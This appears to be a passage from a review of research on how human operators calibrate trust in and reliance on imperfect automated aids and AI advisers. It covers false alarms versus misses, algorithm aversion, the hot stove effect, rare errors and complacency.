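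The remaining differences in the table depend on how well the person did. When the aid was wrong and the person had first chosen correctly, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same error in both cases. Alternatively, people may be more likely to follow the aid when they trust it more, and under a delta rule, higher trust falls further after an error. People might also be reasonably annoyed with an aid whose advice led them to give up a correct answer. There was no such bias after correct advice, where the trust gains of 1.6 and 1.9 did not differ significantly.

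Correct advice also raised trust more when it corrected someone's wrong first choice (1.9 points) than when they had already been right (1.2 points), which is a contrast effect. This difference is harder to justify if trust is only an estimate of how often the aid is right, but it makes sense if trust also includes how useful the aid is. The corresponding difference for errors, a fall of 5.0 points compared with 4.2, was not statistically significant.

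With changes of this size, trust should grow for any aid that is right more than about three-quarters of the time. In an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) at Dalhousie University in Canada, 98 people judged whether patterns of coloured squares were mainly blue or mainly orange, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability for one group and worsened by the same amount for the other. Trust fell in both groups. Contrary to the prediction, it kept falling in the improving group even after the aid had become perfect.

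Dalhousie University's account of the study suggests that people decided early that the aid wasn't worth considering and then stopped paying attention to it. They also received no feedback, so they could not easily see that it had improved. Trust did rise in a second experiment, where the aid improved from 70% to 100%. A bad start may therefore matter more than the later trend, although the two experiments also differed in how much the aid improved.

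A later experiment did not reproduce the fall in trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used the same task with 80 new people, but asked them for an answer before showing the aid's advice. Trust did not change significantly in either group. When the aid disagreed with them, people tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between the groups was. In Rittenberg's experiment, people's accuracy had also followed the aid's reliability, which suggests that they kept using its advice even as they reported less trust in it.

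People's behaviour reflected changes in the aid that their trust ratings did not. They may have judged each recommendation against what they had seen in the squares. If so, they would agree more often with a better aid without having learned anything about it, which is Schuler's objection to using agreement as a measure.

### From a gradual belief to a sudden change of policy

A small change in belief can completely change what an operator does. Suppose the operator can't check alarms, and wrongly ignoring an alarm is as bad as wrongly complying with one, so complying is best when more than half of alarms are true. The operator initially believes that 40% of alarms are true, when 70% are, and updates this belief by a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05. On average, the operator's estimate passes 50% after about eight alarms. If the operator always chooses the best response given their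 belief, they ignore every alarm before that point and comply with every alarm afterwards, so a rise of 10 percentage points in belief moves the compliance rate from 0% to 100%.

People would cross the threshold at different times because they start with different beliefs, learn at different rates and care differently about each kind of error. So the group's average compliance would rise smoothly even if each person's changed abruptly, which fits the drone experiments.

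The same mechanism can make a strict rule look like probability matching. Suppose 55% of alarms are true and the operator has a fast learning rate of 0.2. The operator's estimate will keep moving above and below 0.5, so if they comply whenever it is above 0.5, they will comply with roughly 60% of alarms. This happens because they give too much weight to the last few alarms, not because they choose at random or try to match the rate of true alarms.

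None of these experiments tested whether people change how they use an aid when their belief about its reliability crosses a threshold. The closest evidence comes from Hutchinson and colleagues, whose students accepted more advice when they rated the aid above themselves. Someone choosing between the aid's answer and their own would naturally switch where the two ratings are equal, but the same result would appear if acceptance rose gradually with the difference between the ratings.

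In the original experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs about the AI were fairly weakly linked to how often they delegated to it. Someone who would delegate half of the questions would delegate only about 54% if their belief were 10 points higher. Individuals could still have switched suddenly, because pooling people with different thresholds would also produce a gentle slope. People with more self-confidence delegated less than others with the same level of belief about the AI.

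Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model beliefs and delegation together, and Strickland and colleagues say they modelled only the students' estimates, not whether the students accepted the advice. Strickland and colleagues point to a model by Wang and colleagues that does cover acceptance, but the participants in that study were told how reliable the aid was and did not have to learn it.

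To test directly whether people act on a threshold, experimenters could record each person's belief about the alarms' reliability after every alarm, and whether they complied, ignored it or checked. They could then change the payoffs partway through without changing the aid. If people use a threshold, those with beliefs between the old and new thresholds should switch policy at once, and the others should carry on as before. Recording beliefs would also help to show whether a sudden switch happened because a gradually changing belief crossed a threshold or because the belief itself jumped, as it does in Gallistel's model and sometimes in the two-kernel rule, since the two look the same in behaviour alone.

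## Which errors change behaviour most

Researchers have long suspected that people react more to some kinds of mistake than to others, although in the simplest learning rules any wrong output lowers the operator's estimate by the same amount. Most of their experiments compare false alarms with misses.

### False alarms and misses

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that each type of error should affect only one response. False alarms lower the PPV, so they should make people less willing to act on alarms. Misses lower the NPV, so they should make people less willing to do nothing while the aid is silent. For example, an operator who knows that every silence is correct has no reason to watch for missed threats, however many false alarms there have been.

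Dixon and Wickens (2006) found some support for this in simulated drone flights, where people steered, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems with the help of an imperfect alarm. False alarms went with poorer handling of system failures, while misses went with poorer performance on the other tasks, presumably because people were then watching the gauges themselves. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

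Other results from the same laboratory fit less well. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during a similar mission. An aid prone to false alarms drew the pilots' attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, an effect expected only from misses. But these early experiments had little statistical power, and participants typically encountered only two or three errors of the relevant type.

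Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a stronger test with 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student steered with a joystick while watching a gauge, and had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether the reading was safe. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid. The other three had these:

| Aid | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
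|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False alarms only | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Misses only | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Students with the false-alarm aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. Even the unaided students reported the same failures faster, in 0.91 seconds. As Meyer's account predicts, misses did not slow compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds.

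The steering results fit Meyer's account less well. Dixon and colleagues measured steering in the first few seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure, when a student who trusted the aid's silence could ignore the gauge. Students with the miss-prone aid steered poorly, as expected, but so did students with the false-alarm aid, even though it never missed a failure. The false-alarm group's average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

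Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons why false alarms might lower reliance. The frequent alerts may have distracted students from steering. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have made students think the aid was generally poor. Or students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. Dixon and colleagues doubt this last explanation because these students responded more slowly than anyone else.

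This explanation deserves more weight than the researchers give it. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so silence at the start of a trial usually meant that an alarm was coming and that the student would have to work out whether it was true. Looking ahead would be a sensible way to prepare, and a student who did so might still look again when the alarm sounded. These students also had only eight silent trials from which to learn that silence was safe, while students with the perfect aid had 40.

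The students' final answers also suggest that false alarms reduced reliance less than the steering scores imply. When the false-alarm aid was rightly silent, students agreed 92% of the time that nothing was wrong, compared with 93% for the perfect aid. So false alarms may have changed how much students looked at the gauge without changing what they decided.

In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Rice found a more symmetrical pattern. People searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was 55% to 100% reliable. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance.

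People seem to judge an aid's alarms and silences separately, though errors in one also somewhat affect how they judge the other. In the Illinois experiment, when the aid was right, students in the false-alarm group agreed with 93% of alarms and 92% of silences, while students in the miss group agreed with 100% of alarms and 82% of silences. A single level of trust, lowered by any error, would make compliance and reliance rise and fall together, so it can't easily explain why one group was more compliant and the other more reliant. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, also concluded from a target-search task that more than one process must be involved.

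The effect of false alarms on how people respond to an aid's silences may depend on what is at stake. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016) compared aids prone to false alarms with aids prone to misses, and varied how risky the situation seemed. When the risk seemed high, people with the false-alarm aid checked more after both alarms and silences, while people with the miss-prone aid checked a lot only after silences. Someone worried about missing a threat may take any sign of a faulty aid as a reason to check for themselves.

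The ease of noticing false alarms can't fully explain why they lower reliance. They also lowered it in a task where a red or green light accompanied every case and people received feedback each time, which made false alarms and misses equally visible.

Differences in design could explain why some experiments found leakage and others found little. In the early drone flights, the gauges had red and green zones that people could read at a glance, so they had little reason to look before an alarm, whereas the later gauge required arithmetic. The later experiment also had many more errors and measured steering continuously, which could detect small shifts of attention that a count of right answers would miss.

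The drone and chemical-plant experiments described earlier can't settle the dispute because they varied how often threats or faults occurred. That moves the PPV and NPV in opposite directions, so a change in reliance could come from either. The cockpit experiment by Onnasch and colleagues avoided this problem because the warning lights differed only in their number of misses. While the light was on, students in every group spent less time on the gauges as the session went on. This supports half of Meyer's prediction, that misses don't affect compliance. The dispute is about the other half, that false alarms don't affect reliance.

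### How much each error counts

Even if false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance, people might be more sensitive to one error than to the other. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that blind compliance dropped by about 25% when the share of alarms that were correct (PPV) fell from 0.90 to 0.70. Blind reliance dropped by about as much when the share of silences that were correct (NPV) fell from 0.98 to 0.93. A 5-point fall in NPV therefore had about the same effect as a 20-point fall in PPV.

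This could be reasonable if people think a missed threat is worse than a false alarm. A 5-point fall in NPV adds 0.05*M* to the benefit of checking when the aid is silent, where *M* is the harm from missing a real threat. A 20-point fall in PPV adds 0.20*F* to the benefit of checking an alarm, where *F* is the harm from responding to a false one. The two are equal when *M* is four times *F*. Many real operators would probably consider a miss at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

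Günzler and Manzey describe a similar asymmetry in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*. People seem to accept a little uncertainty when they comply with an alarm, but not when they go against it.

People may instead respond to relative changes in the aid's error rate. When the NPV falls from 0.98 to 0.93, the share of silences that are wrong rises 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. When the PPV falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the share of alarms that are false triples, from 10% to 30%. On this scale, the two changes are nearly the same size, so there would be no special sensitivity to misses to explain.

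Schuler's meta-analysis gives some reason to prefer this second account. Across studies, blind reliance rose only slightly faster with NPV than blind compliance did with PPV. If people always treated misses as four times as bad as false alarms, the difference should be much larger. But the meta-analysis mixes very different tasks. An experiment that tested alarms and silences at the same reliability could separate the two accounts more cleanly.

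The operator's other work also affects which error does more harm overall. Zhao et al. (2019) reviewed two studies of people doing another task in an automated vehicle and concluded that misses seemed to hurt that task more than false alarms did. A driver who expects misses has to keep watching the road, while one who expects false alarms may only have to look up when an alarm sounds. In the Illinois experiment, by contrast, false alarms occurred in nearly half of all trials and left little time free of interruptions.

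### Errors on easy and hard cases

An aid can also make mistakes that its operator would never make. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an automated aid. When the aid made errors on easy cases, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult cases, where they most needed help.

This is a sensible reaction if cases that are hard for people are also hard for the aid. A colleague who can't do simple sums is unlikely to be good at calculus. But AI systems often fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". An operator who assumes an AI has human strengths and weaknesses will then reject good advice on hard cases.

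In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks also discourage people from using a generative AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

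Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams. For each diagram, they named the most they would pay, and the computer picked a random price. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid it, wrote a prompt, and earned 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth. Someone who doesn't mind risk and thinks the tool has a 70% chance of success should bid 35 cents.

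| Errors in ten attempts | Value of a chance at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More errors lowered the average bid, but only by 22% between the first row and the last, while the success rate fell by 44%. Participants may have bid low because they doubted their own prompts, but a constant percentage discount for this would still have left bids falling by 44%. Ten attempts are not much evidence, so some caution in adjusting bids was reasonable. Biswas and colleagues likewise found that people's beliefs about an AI moved only about half as far as the study's benchmark predicted.

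Easy errors did not lower bids significantly more than hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones. The standard error was about one cent, so the real difference could still be as large as the effect of two extra errors, 2 or 3 cents.

The average bid is also a poor test of what participants learned from the pattern. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones. The new diagrams included two easier ones, four of medium difficulty and two harder ones, so the lower and higher bids would roughly cancel out. Equal average bids could therefore mean that participants ignored the pattern or that they learned it well.

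Two other results from Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy errors still matter somewhat. Participants' ratings of AI's usefulness fell slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors also bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it still needs confirming in a new experiment.

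The older and newer findings may differ because people found out about the errors in different ways. In a search task, people can see for themselves when an aid gets an easy case wrong, but may never notice an error on a hard one. So an aid that makes easy errors will seem less reliable than one that makes hard errors, even if it is not. Anthis and colleagues showed participants the result of every attempt and then a summary of all ten, so easy and hard errors were equally visible.

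### Obvious errors

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, one reason people use similarly reliable aids differently is that some aids' errors are more obvious than others'. Obvious errors might lower an operator's estimate of an aid because the operator notices more of them and may also give each one more weight.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates of an aid's reliability depend on noticeable errors and on how much experience they have with the aid. It distinguishes sensitive estimates, which are higher for more reliable aids, from calibrated estimates, which match the aid's true reliability.

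In a study by Onnasch and colleagues, students estimated the reliability of four warning lights at 67%, 72%, 80% and 87%. The true figures were 69%, 75%, 88% and 94%. The estimates rose with true reliability but were too low, especially for the two best lights. Misses that the students didn't notice should have raised their estimates, so they may have given too much weight to the misses they did notice. They may also have avoided the top of the scale.

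In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) examined how people respond just after an AI gives advice that seems plainly wrong to them. They asked 377 people to judge whether the faces in 160 photographs belonged to people over 21. For each photograph, participants gave a probability, saw which answer the AI rated more likely, and could then revise their probability. Participants never learned the right answers, so the study concerns perceived mistakes. The researchers counted a perceived mistake when a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant revised their probability by no more than 5 percentage points.

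On the photograph after a blatant mistake, participants revised their answer 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% at other times. This gap overstates the effect of the mistake, because the definition of a blatant mistake picks out people who ignored the AI's advice, many of whom rarely followed it anyway. When Kovach and colleagues compared participants with themselves and controlled for the round and the current recommendation, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer significant. Participants still moved 0.7 points less towards the AI's answer, a tiny but statistically significant difference.

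Most people took surprising advice into account. When they put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI disagreed, they raised their estimate by 29 percentage points on average. This was reasonable, because the AI was right about 76% of the time and their own first answers only 62% of the time. An AI answer that seems obviously wrong can therefore make people doubt their own judgement as well as the AI.

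Errors that look equally bad can also differ in how much harm they do. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked people to decide whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if at least 6 inches of snow fell. A forecast of 4 inches leads to the wrong decision if 6 inches fall, but a forecast of 3 inches followed by 5 is just as inaccurate and does no harm, because the school should stay open either way.

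Short also suggests that people may forgive errors caused by unpredictable weather more readily than errors in the forecasting algorithm. One experiment, with 208 people, used weather errors, and another, with 163, used algorithm errors, so any difference between the two kinds of error could also reflect a difference between the groups. Overall, people trusted and used the forecasts more when they were 90% reliable than when they were 70% reliable, but they tended to use the better forecasts less than they should have.

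### Early and late errors

Whether early or late errors do more damage depends partly on when researchers measure the effect. If operators update their estimate of the aid's reliability by a delta rule, late errors lower the final estimate more than early ones.

An early error can do lasting damage if the operator then stops using the aid and never sees how it would have performed. Suppose an operator is right 60% of the time alone, and uses an aid only while they believe it is at least that accurate. They start with a Bayesian prior equivalent to having seen four successes and two errors, which gives an estimate of 67%. If the aid is wrong in the first case, the estimate falls to 57% and the operator stops using it. If its first error comes in the tenth case instead, the estimate after that error is 81% and the operator keeps using it.

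An aid that is right 80% of the time will be wrong on the first case for one operator in five. All of those operators would abandon an aid much better than they are. Participants who receive feedback on the aid after every case, as in the drone and vessel experiments, can avoid this mistake because they see its later successes even if they ignore its advice.

Rittenberg's experiment with improving and worsening aids nearly tested timing directly, because both groups had about the same number of errors in a different order. But trust fell in both groups, and Holland and colleagues did not reproduce the fall. These experiments therefore don't establish that early errors generally matter more than late ones.

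### Algorithm aversion

The best-known claim about reactions to errors is that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) made this claim and called the behaviour algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen how the model's forecasts turned out were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

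People who have never seen a model at work may expect it to be nearly perfect, and reasonably lower their opinion when it makes mistakes. But people also chose a worse human forecaster over a better model, which is harder to justify. They seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

Later experiments support the weaker claim that errors reduce use. Bids for the diagram tool fell as its errors increased, and people in Short's experiments used the best forecasts too little. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) found that even a few confident wrong answers from an AI damaged trust, which then recovered slowly.

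People often keep using an aid that makes many mistakes. In Schuler's five-aid experiment, a third of the best aid's alarms were false, yet students complied blindly with more of its alarms as the session went on. People who had seen the diagram tool fail half the time still bid 21 cents on average to use it. Anthis and colleagues point to research on "algorithm appreciation", people's preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's.

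Few of these experiments test whether people are harsher on machines than on other people, because that requires a human adviser who makes the same mistakes. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) came closer by giving people identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people revised their beliefs in much the same way under both labels. This is evidence against a general dislike of advice from AI, but it doesn't show how people react after seeing each kind of adviser fail.

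Differences in the choice people face may explain much of the disagreement. Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to either the model's forecasts or a human's for a whole set, so they could not overrule the model in only some cases. Operators with an alarm or an AI adviser can usually decide case by case, so after an error they may check the next output instead of abandoning the aid.

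## What operators learn when errors are rare or go unseen

An operator can react to an aid's error only after finding out about it. In the drone and vessel experiments, participants got feedback after every trial, but most jobs provide much less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who saw the right answers matched their use of a language model's advice to its accuracy after only a few rounds. But people usually ask an AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its mistakes. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive much later, and some historical, personal and political questions never get a definite answer.

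The operator's own decision can also hide the outcome. A university that rejects an applicant never sees how that applicant would have done there. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people typically find out whether an AI was right only when they follow its recommendation.

### What each policy reveals

| Policy | What the operator sees | What the operator can miss |
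|---|---|---|
| Check every output | Every error, if the checks are accurate | Errors that the check repeats |
| Check a random one in ten | About one error in ten, plus any that do visible harm | Most errors that do no visible harm |
| Always follow without checking | Errors that do visible harm | Errors whose harm is delayed or hidden |
| Never follow or check | Visible harm that the aid would have prevented | Improvements in the aid |

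How much operators learn from ignoring an aid depends on the aid. Someone who ignores a true fire alarm will soon find out about the fire, but an employer who ignores an AI's advice to hire someone learns nothing about how that person would have performed. Complying can also hide whether the aid was right. If an operator shuts down a pump when an alarm sounds, the pump can't fail, so a true alarm may look like a false one.

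Many operators check an aid's alarms but not the cases it doesn't flag, so they learn about only one kind of error. The hypothetical airport aid described earlier makes 495 false alarms and five misses per 10,000 bags. Staff who open every flagged bag and no others will see all the false alarms and none of the misses. They will learn the aid's PPV quite accurately but almost nothing about its NPV.

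### How extreme policies sustain themselves

An operator who stops using a good aid after an early error, as in the previous section, never sees the evidence that the aid is good. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and show that it creates a bias against new and risky options in people who repeat what has worked.

Suppose, as before, that the operator is right 60% of the time alone, starts with a belief equivalent to having seen the aid succeed four times and fail twice, and stops using the aid for good once their estimate of its accuracy falls below 60%. If the aid is right 80% of the time, about 28% of operators will eventually abandon it, most of them after the first case. If it is right only 40% of the time, all of them will eventually abandon it. Operators who overestimate the aid therefore discover their mistake, but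 those who underestimate it may not.

Learning more slowly reduces this bias. If operators' starting beliefs were twice as firm, equivalent to eight successes and four failures, only about 11% would abandon the good aid. But operators would also keep using the bad one for longer, about six cases on average instead of 3.4. Denrell and March also point out this drawback. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, a later paper by Denrell, extends the argument to people who use an option less after a bad experience but don't avoid it completely.

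This explains how people who never follow an aid's advice can get stuck ignoring it, especially when the aid is an AI system that improves quickly. Someone who stopped using a model last year because it made mistakes may still be judging it by those mistakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* describes people in this position as stuck in "forever hesitation", because they never get enough evidence to decide whether the machine is better than they are.

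An operator who overestimates an aid's accuracy can keep following it every time only if its errors stay hidden, since visible errors would correct the estimate. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, but the operator notices harm from only one error in five. If the operator never checks the aid, it will seem to be right 98% of the time.

Students in the drone experiments saw every result, so hidden outcomes can't explain their extreme policies. Hidden outcomes may matter more in workplaces, where operators have fewer chances to discover that a policy is wrong.

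### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

People who get no feedback still form opinions about an aid. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict from profiles whether a speed-dating participant wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, people saw a model's answer and could change their own. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to answer confidently. The model's answer matched most people's in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right in 70% of them in every group.

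All three groups then saw the same predictions on ten harder cases. People whose model had agreed with them more often earlier were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, although the three models had been equally accurate.

In six of the first 20 cases, most people's confident answers were wrong. A perfect model would therefore have agreed with the majority only 14 times, and would probably have seemed less accurate than the model that made all the same mistakes they did.

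Agreement is a better guide to a model's accuracy when people's confident answers are usually right. Suppose someone is right in 90% of the yes-or-no cases they feel sure about, and the model's errors are independent of theirs. A model that is right 95% of the time will agree with them in 86% of these cases, and one that is right 70% of the time will agree in 66%. If the person is right in only 70% of the cases they feel sure about, the agreement rates are 68% and 58%, which makes the two models much harder to tell apart.

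In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 other people that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases. People followed the more accurate model more, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a detectable effect. A third experiment, again without feedback, varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. When the model disagreed with an answer they were confident in, people followed it less, but only if it had agreed with their other confident answers.

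Kovach and colleagues also gave participants no feedback. They found no overall change in how people used the AI's advice as they gained experience, though opposite changes in different people could have cancelled out in the average.

### Errors too rare to learn from

Operators learn little about an aid that is almost always right, even with complete feedback. An aid that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of making no errors in 100 cases. An operator would need to see about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

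A reviewer who checks one output in ten will see about one in ten of the errors, so they need 1,000 outputs to learn as much as someone who checks every output learns from 100. Suppose an aid makes errors in 1% of its outputs and ten reviewers each check a different 100. About four would find no errors, four would find one, and two or three would find more, so they could easily disagree about whether the aid ever makes mistakes.

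People also seem to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. In a 2003 experiment by Barron and Erev, 48 people chose 400 times between two options without knowing the odds. One option always lost 3 points. The other was a gamble that lost 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of 3.2. People chose the gamble about 60% of the time, according to *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003). Checking an aid is like the sure loss because it takes a little time in every case, while following a reliable aid without checking is like the gamble.

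People often avoid a small chance of a large loss when they know the odds but have no experience of the outcomes. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes a choice between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Only 20% of people took the gamble. In another experiment, people knew that they could lose 1 for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. About half took the gamble at first, but after five rounds of feedback people took it 65% of the time.

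Erev suggests that people base each choice on a small sample of past outcomes. If an aid errs with probability *p*, a sample of *k* outcomes will usually contain no errors when (1 − *p*)^*k* is greater than 0.5. This holds for samples of up to 13 cases if the aid is wrong 5% of the time, and up to 68 if it is wrong 1% of the time. An operator who thinks back over the last few dozen cases will therefore usually remember no errors by the more accurate aid.

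Blavatskyy's simpler explanation is that people choose whichever option turns out better most often. This rule correctly predicts the more popular option in all eight choice problems he analysed. An operator following it would never check an aid that was right 99% of the time, however harmful its errors were, because checking would waste time in 99 cases out of 100.

A third possibility is that people don't encounter enough rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this argument to Fox and Hadar. If so, designers could solve the problem by showing operators more of the aid's outcomes. But this can't fully explain the 400-trial experiment, where someone who took the gamble 60% of the time would have suffered the large loss about 24 times.

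People also react late to a rare loss. Erev reports that they were least likely to avoid the gamble three trials after a loss and most likely to avoid it 11 to 16 trials after, whereas a delta rule would predict the strongest reaction immediately. He attributes the delay to people looking for similar sequences in the past, since few resemble one that has just included a rare loss. If operators behave the same way, a reviewer who seems unconcerned just after an error could still become more careful later.

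There is still little evidence that operators underweight an automated aid's rare errors. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, had people identify phishing emails using an imperfect detection system. Feedback brought both their behaviour and their trust ratings closer to the system's reliability, while a description of its reliability improved only the ratings. This shows that experience and description can have different effects, but the system's errors were common, so it doesn't show that operators underweight rare ones.

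### After a long run of correct outputs

Researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring or checking an automated system too little. The related term "automation bias" means giving too much weight to an aid's output and too little to other evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) says that people sometimes depend too much on highly reliable systems because those systems work properly for a long time before their first failure.

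*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator over four half-hour sessions, while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

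After about 20 minutes, people using systems with constant reliability were much worse at noticing malfunctions the system had missed than people using systems whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed these malfunctions very well whether or not reliability changed. Complacency seems to have come from steady reliability combined with having other tasks to do. It didn't require a long run without errors, since one of the constant systems had low reliability.

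Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked more closely at what people do before and after an aid's first error. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault, and students could open instrument readings to check the diagnosis before ordering a repair. The experimenters warned them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and told them to check its diagnoses. If a student ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red, so mistakes were easy to notice.

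In the first experiment, 42 students used the aid for two hours. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students working without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

These students were still checking. They opened 93.5% of the readings needed to verify the correct diagnoses, and this share did not decline significantly over the two hours, though they did open fewer of the readings that were useful but unnecessary. They also checked a little less thoroughly when it took more work, opening 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar effect with AI. In one experiment, 2,784 people annotated data and were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort.

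Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Even an operator who appears to check everything can therefore miss errors and learn nothing from them.

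For the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues recruited 88 new students. Half saw the aid make an error on the first fault. It then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before making an error at the end of the session. The table shows how many students followed that last wrong diagnosis:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
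| One earlier error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single early error reduced the share of students who were misled from 20.4% to 4.5%. Only 11 students were misled in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students significantly easier to mislead, and among those who had seen no earlier error, a smaller share were misled after the longer run than after the shorter one.

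The early error also made checking more thorough. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early error opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't. The difference lasted the full two hours. Trust fell sharply after the error and recovered slowly, so students went on checking even as they came to trust the aid again. In Sanchez's study, participants rated their collision warning system as less trustworthy and less reliable if its errors were more recent.

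It is less clear whether an error restores checking after a long run without one. Students who saw their first error after 20 correct diagnoses had no more faults to handle, because the session ended there. Manzey and colleagues also caution that such habits develop over months and years in real jobs, so two hours of careful checking may be weak evidence of how long the effect would last.

People may also learn only about the kind of error they experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms in training and told the others only that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses were less complacent about the alarms, but just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis from the same aid.

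### When less checking is sensible

People may check a reliable aid less because checking is rarely worthwhile, not because they are complacent. By the rule given earlier, checking an aid that is wrong 1% of the time is worthwhile only if the harm from following a wrong output is more than 100 times the burden of checking. An operator who reasonably never checks will follow every wrong output, so following one is poor evidence of complacency.

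The students in the space capsule seem to have cut back sensibly, since they mainly dropped readings they didn't need. Manzey and colleagues call this optimisation. Missing some malfunctions in the flight simulator may also have been a reasonable trade-off for better steering and fuel management. To judge that, we would need to know how harmful each missed malfunction was compared with mistakes in the other tasks.

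It is much harder to defend opening every reading without taking it in. The operator spends time on the check and gains nothing, and would have done better either to read attentively or to skip it.

The case for checking less also assumes that the aid stays as reliable as it was. If its error rate rises from 1% to 5%, someone who checks every output will find an error about every 20 outputs, while someone who checks one in ten will find one about every 200. An operator who has stopped checking will notice the change only if the errors do visible harm.

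## Training and reliability information

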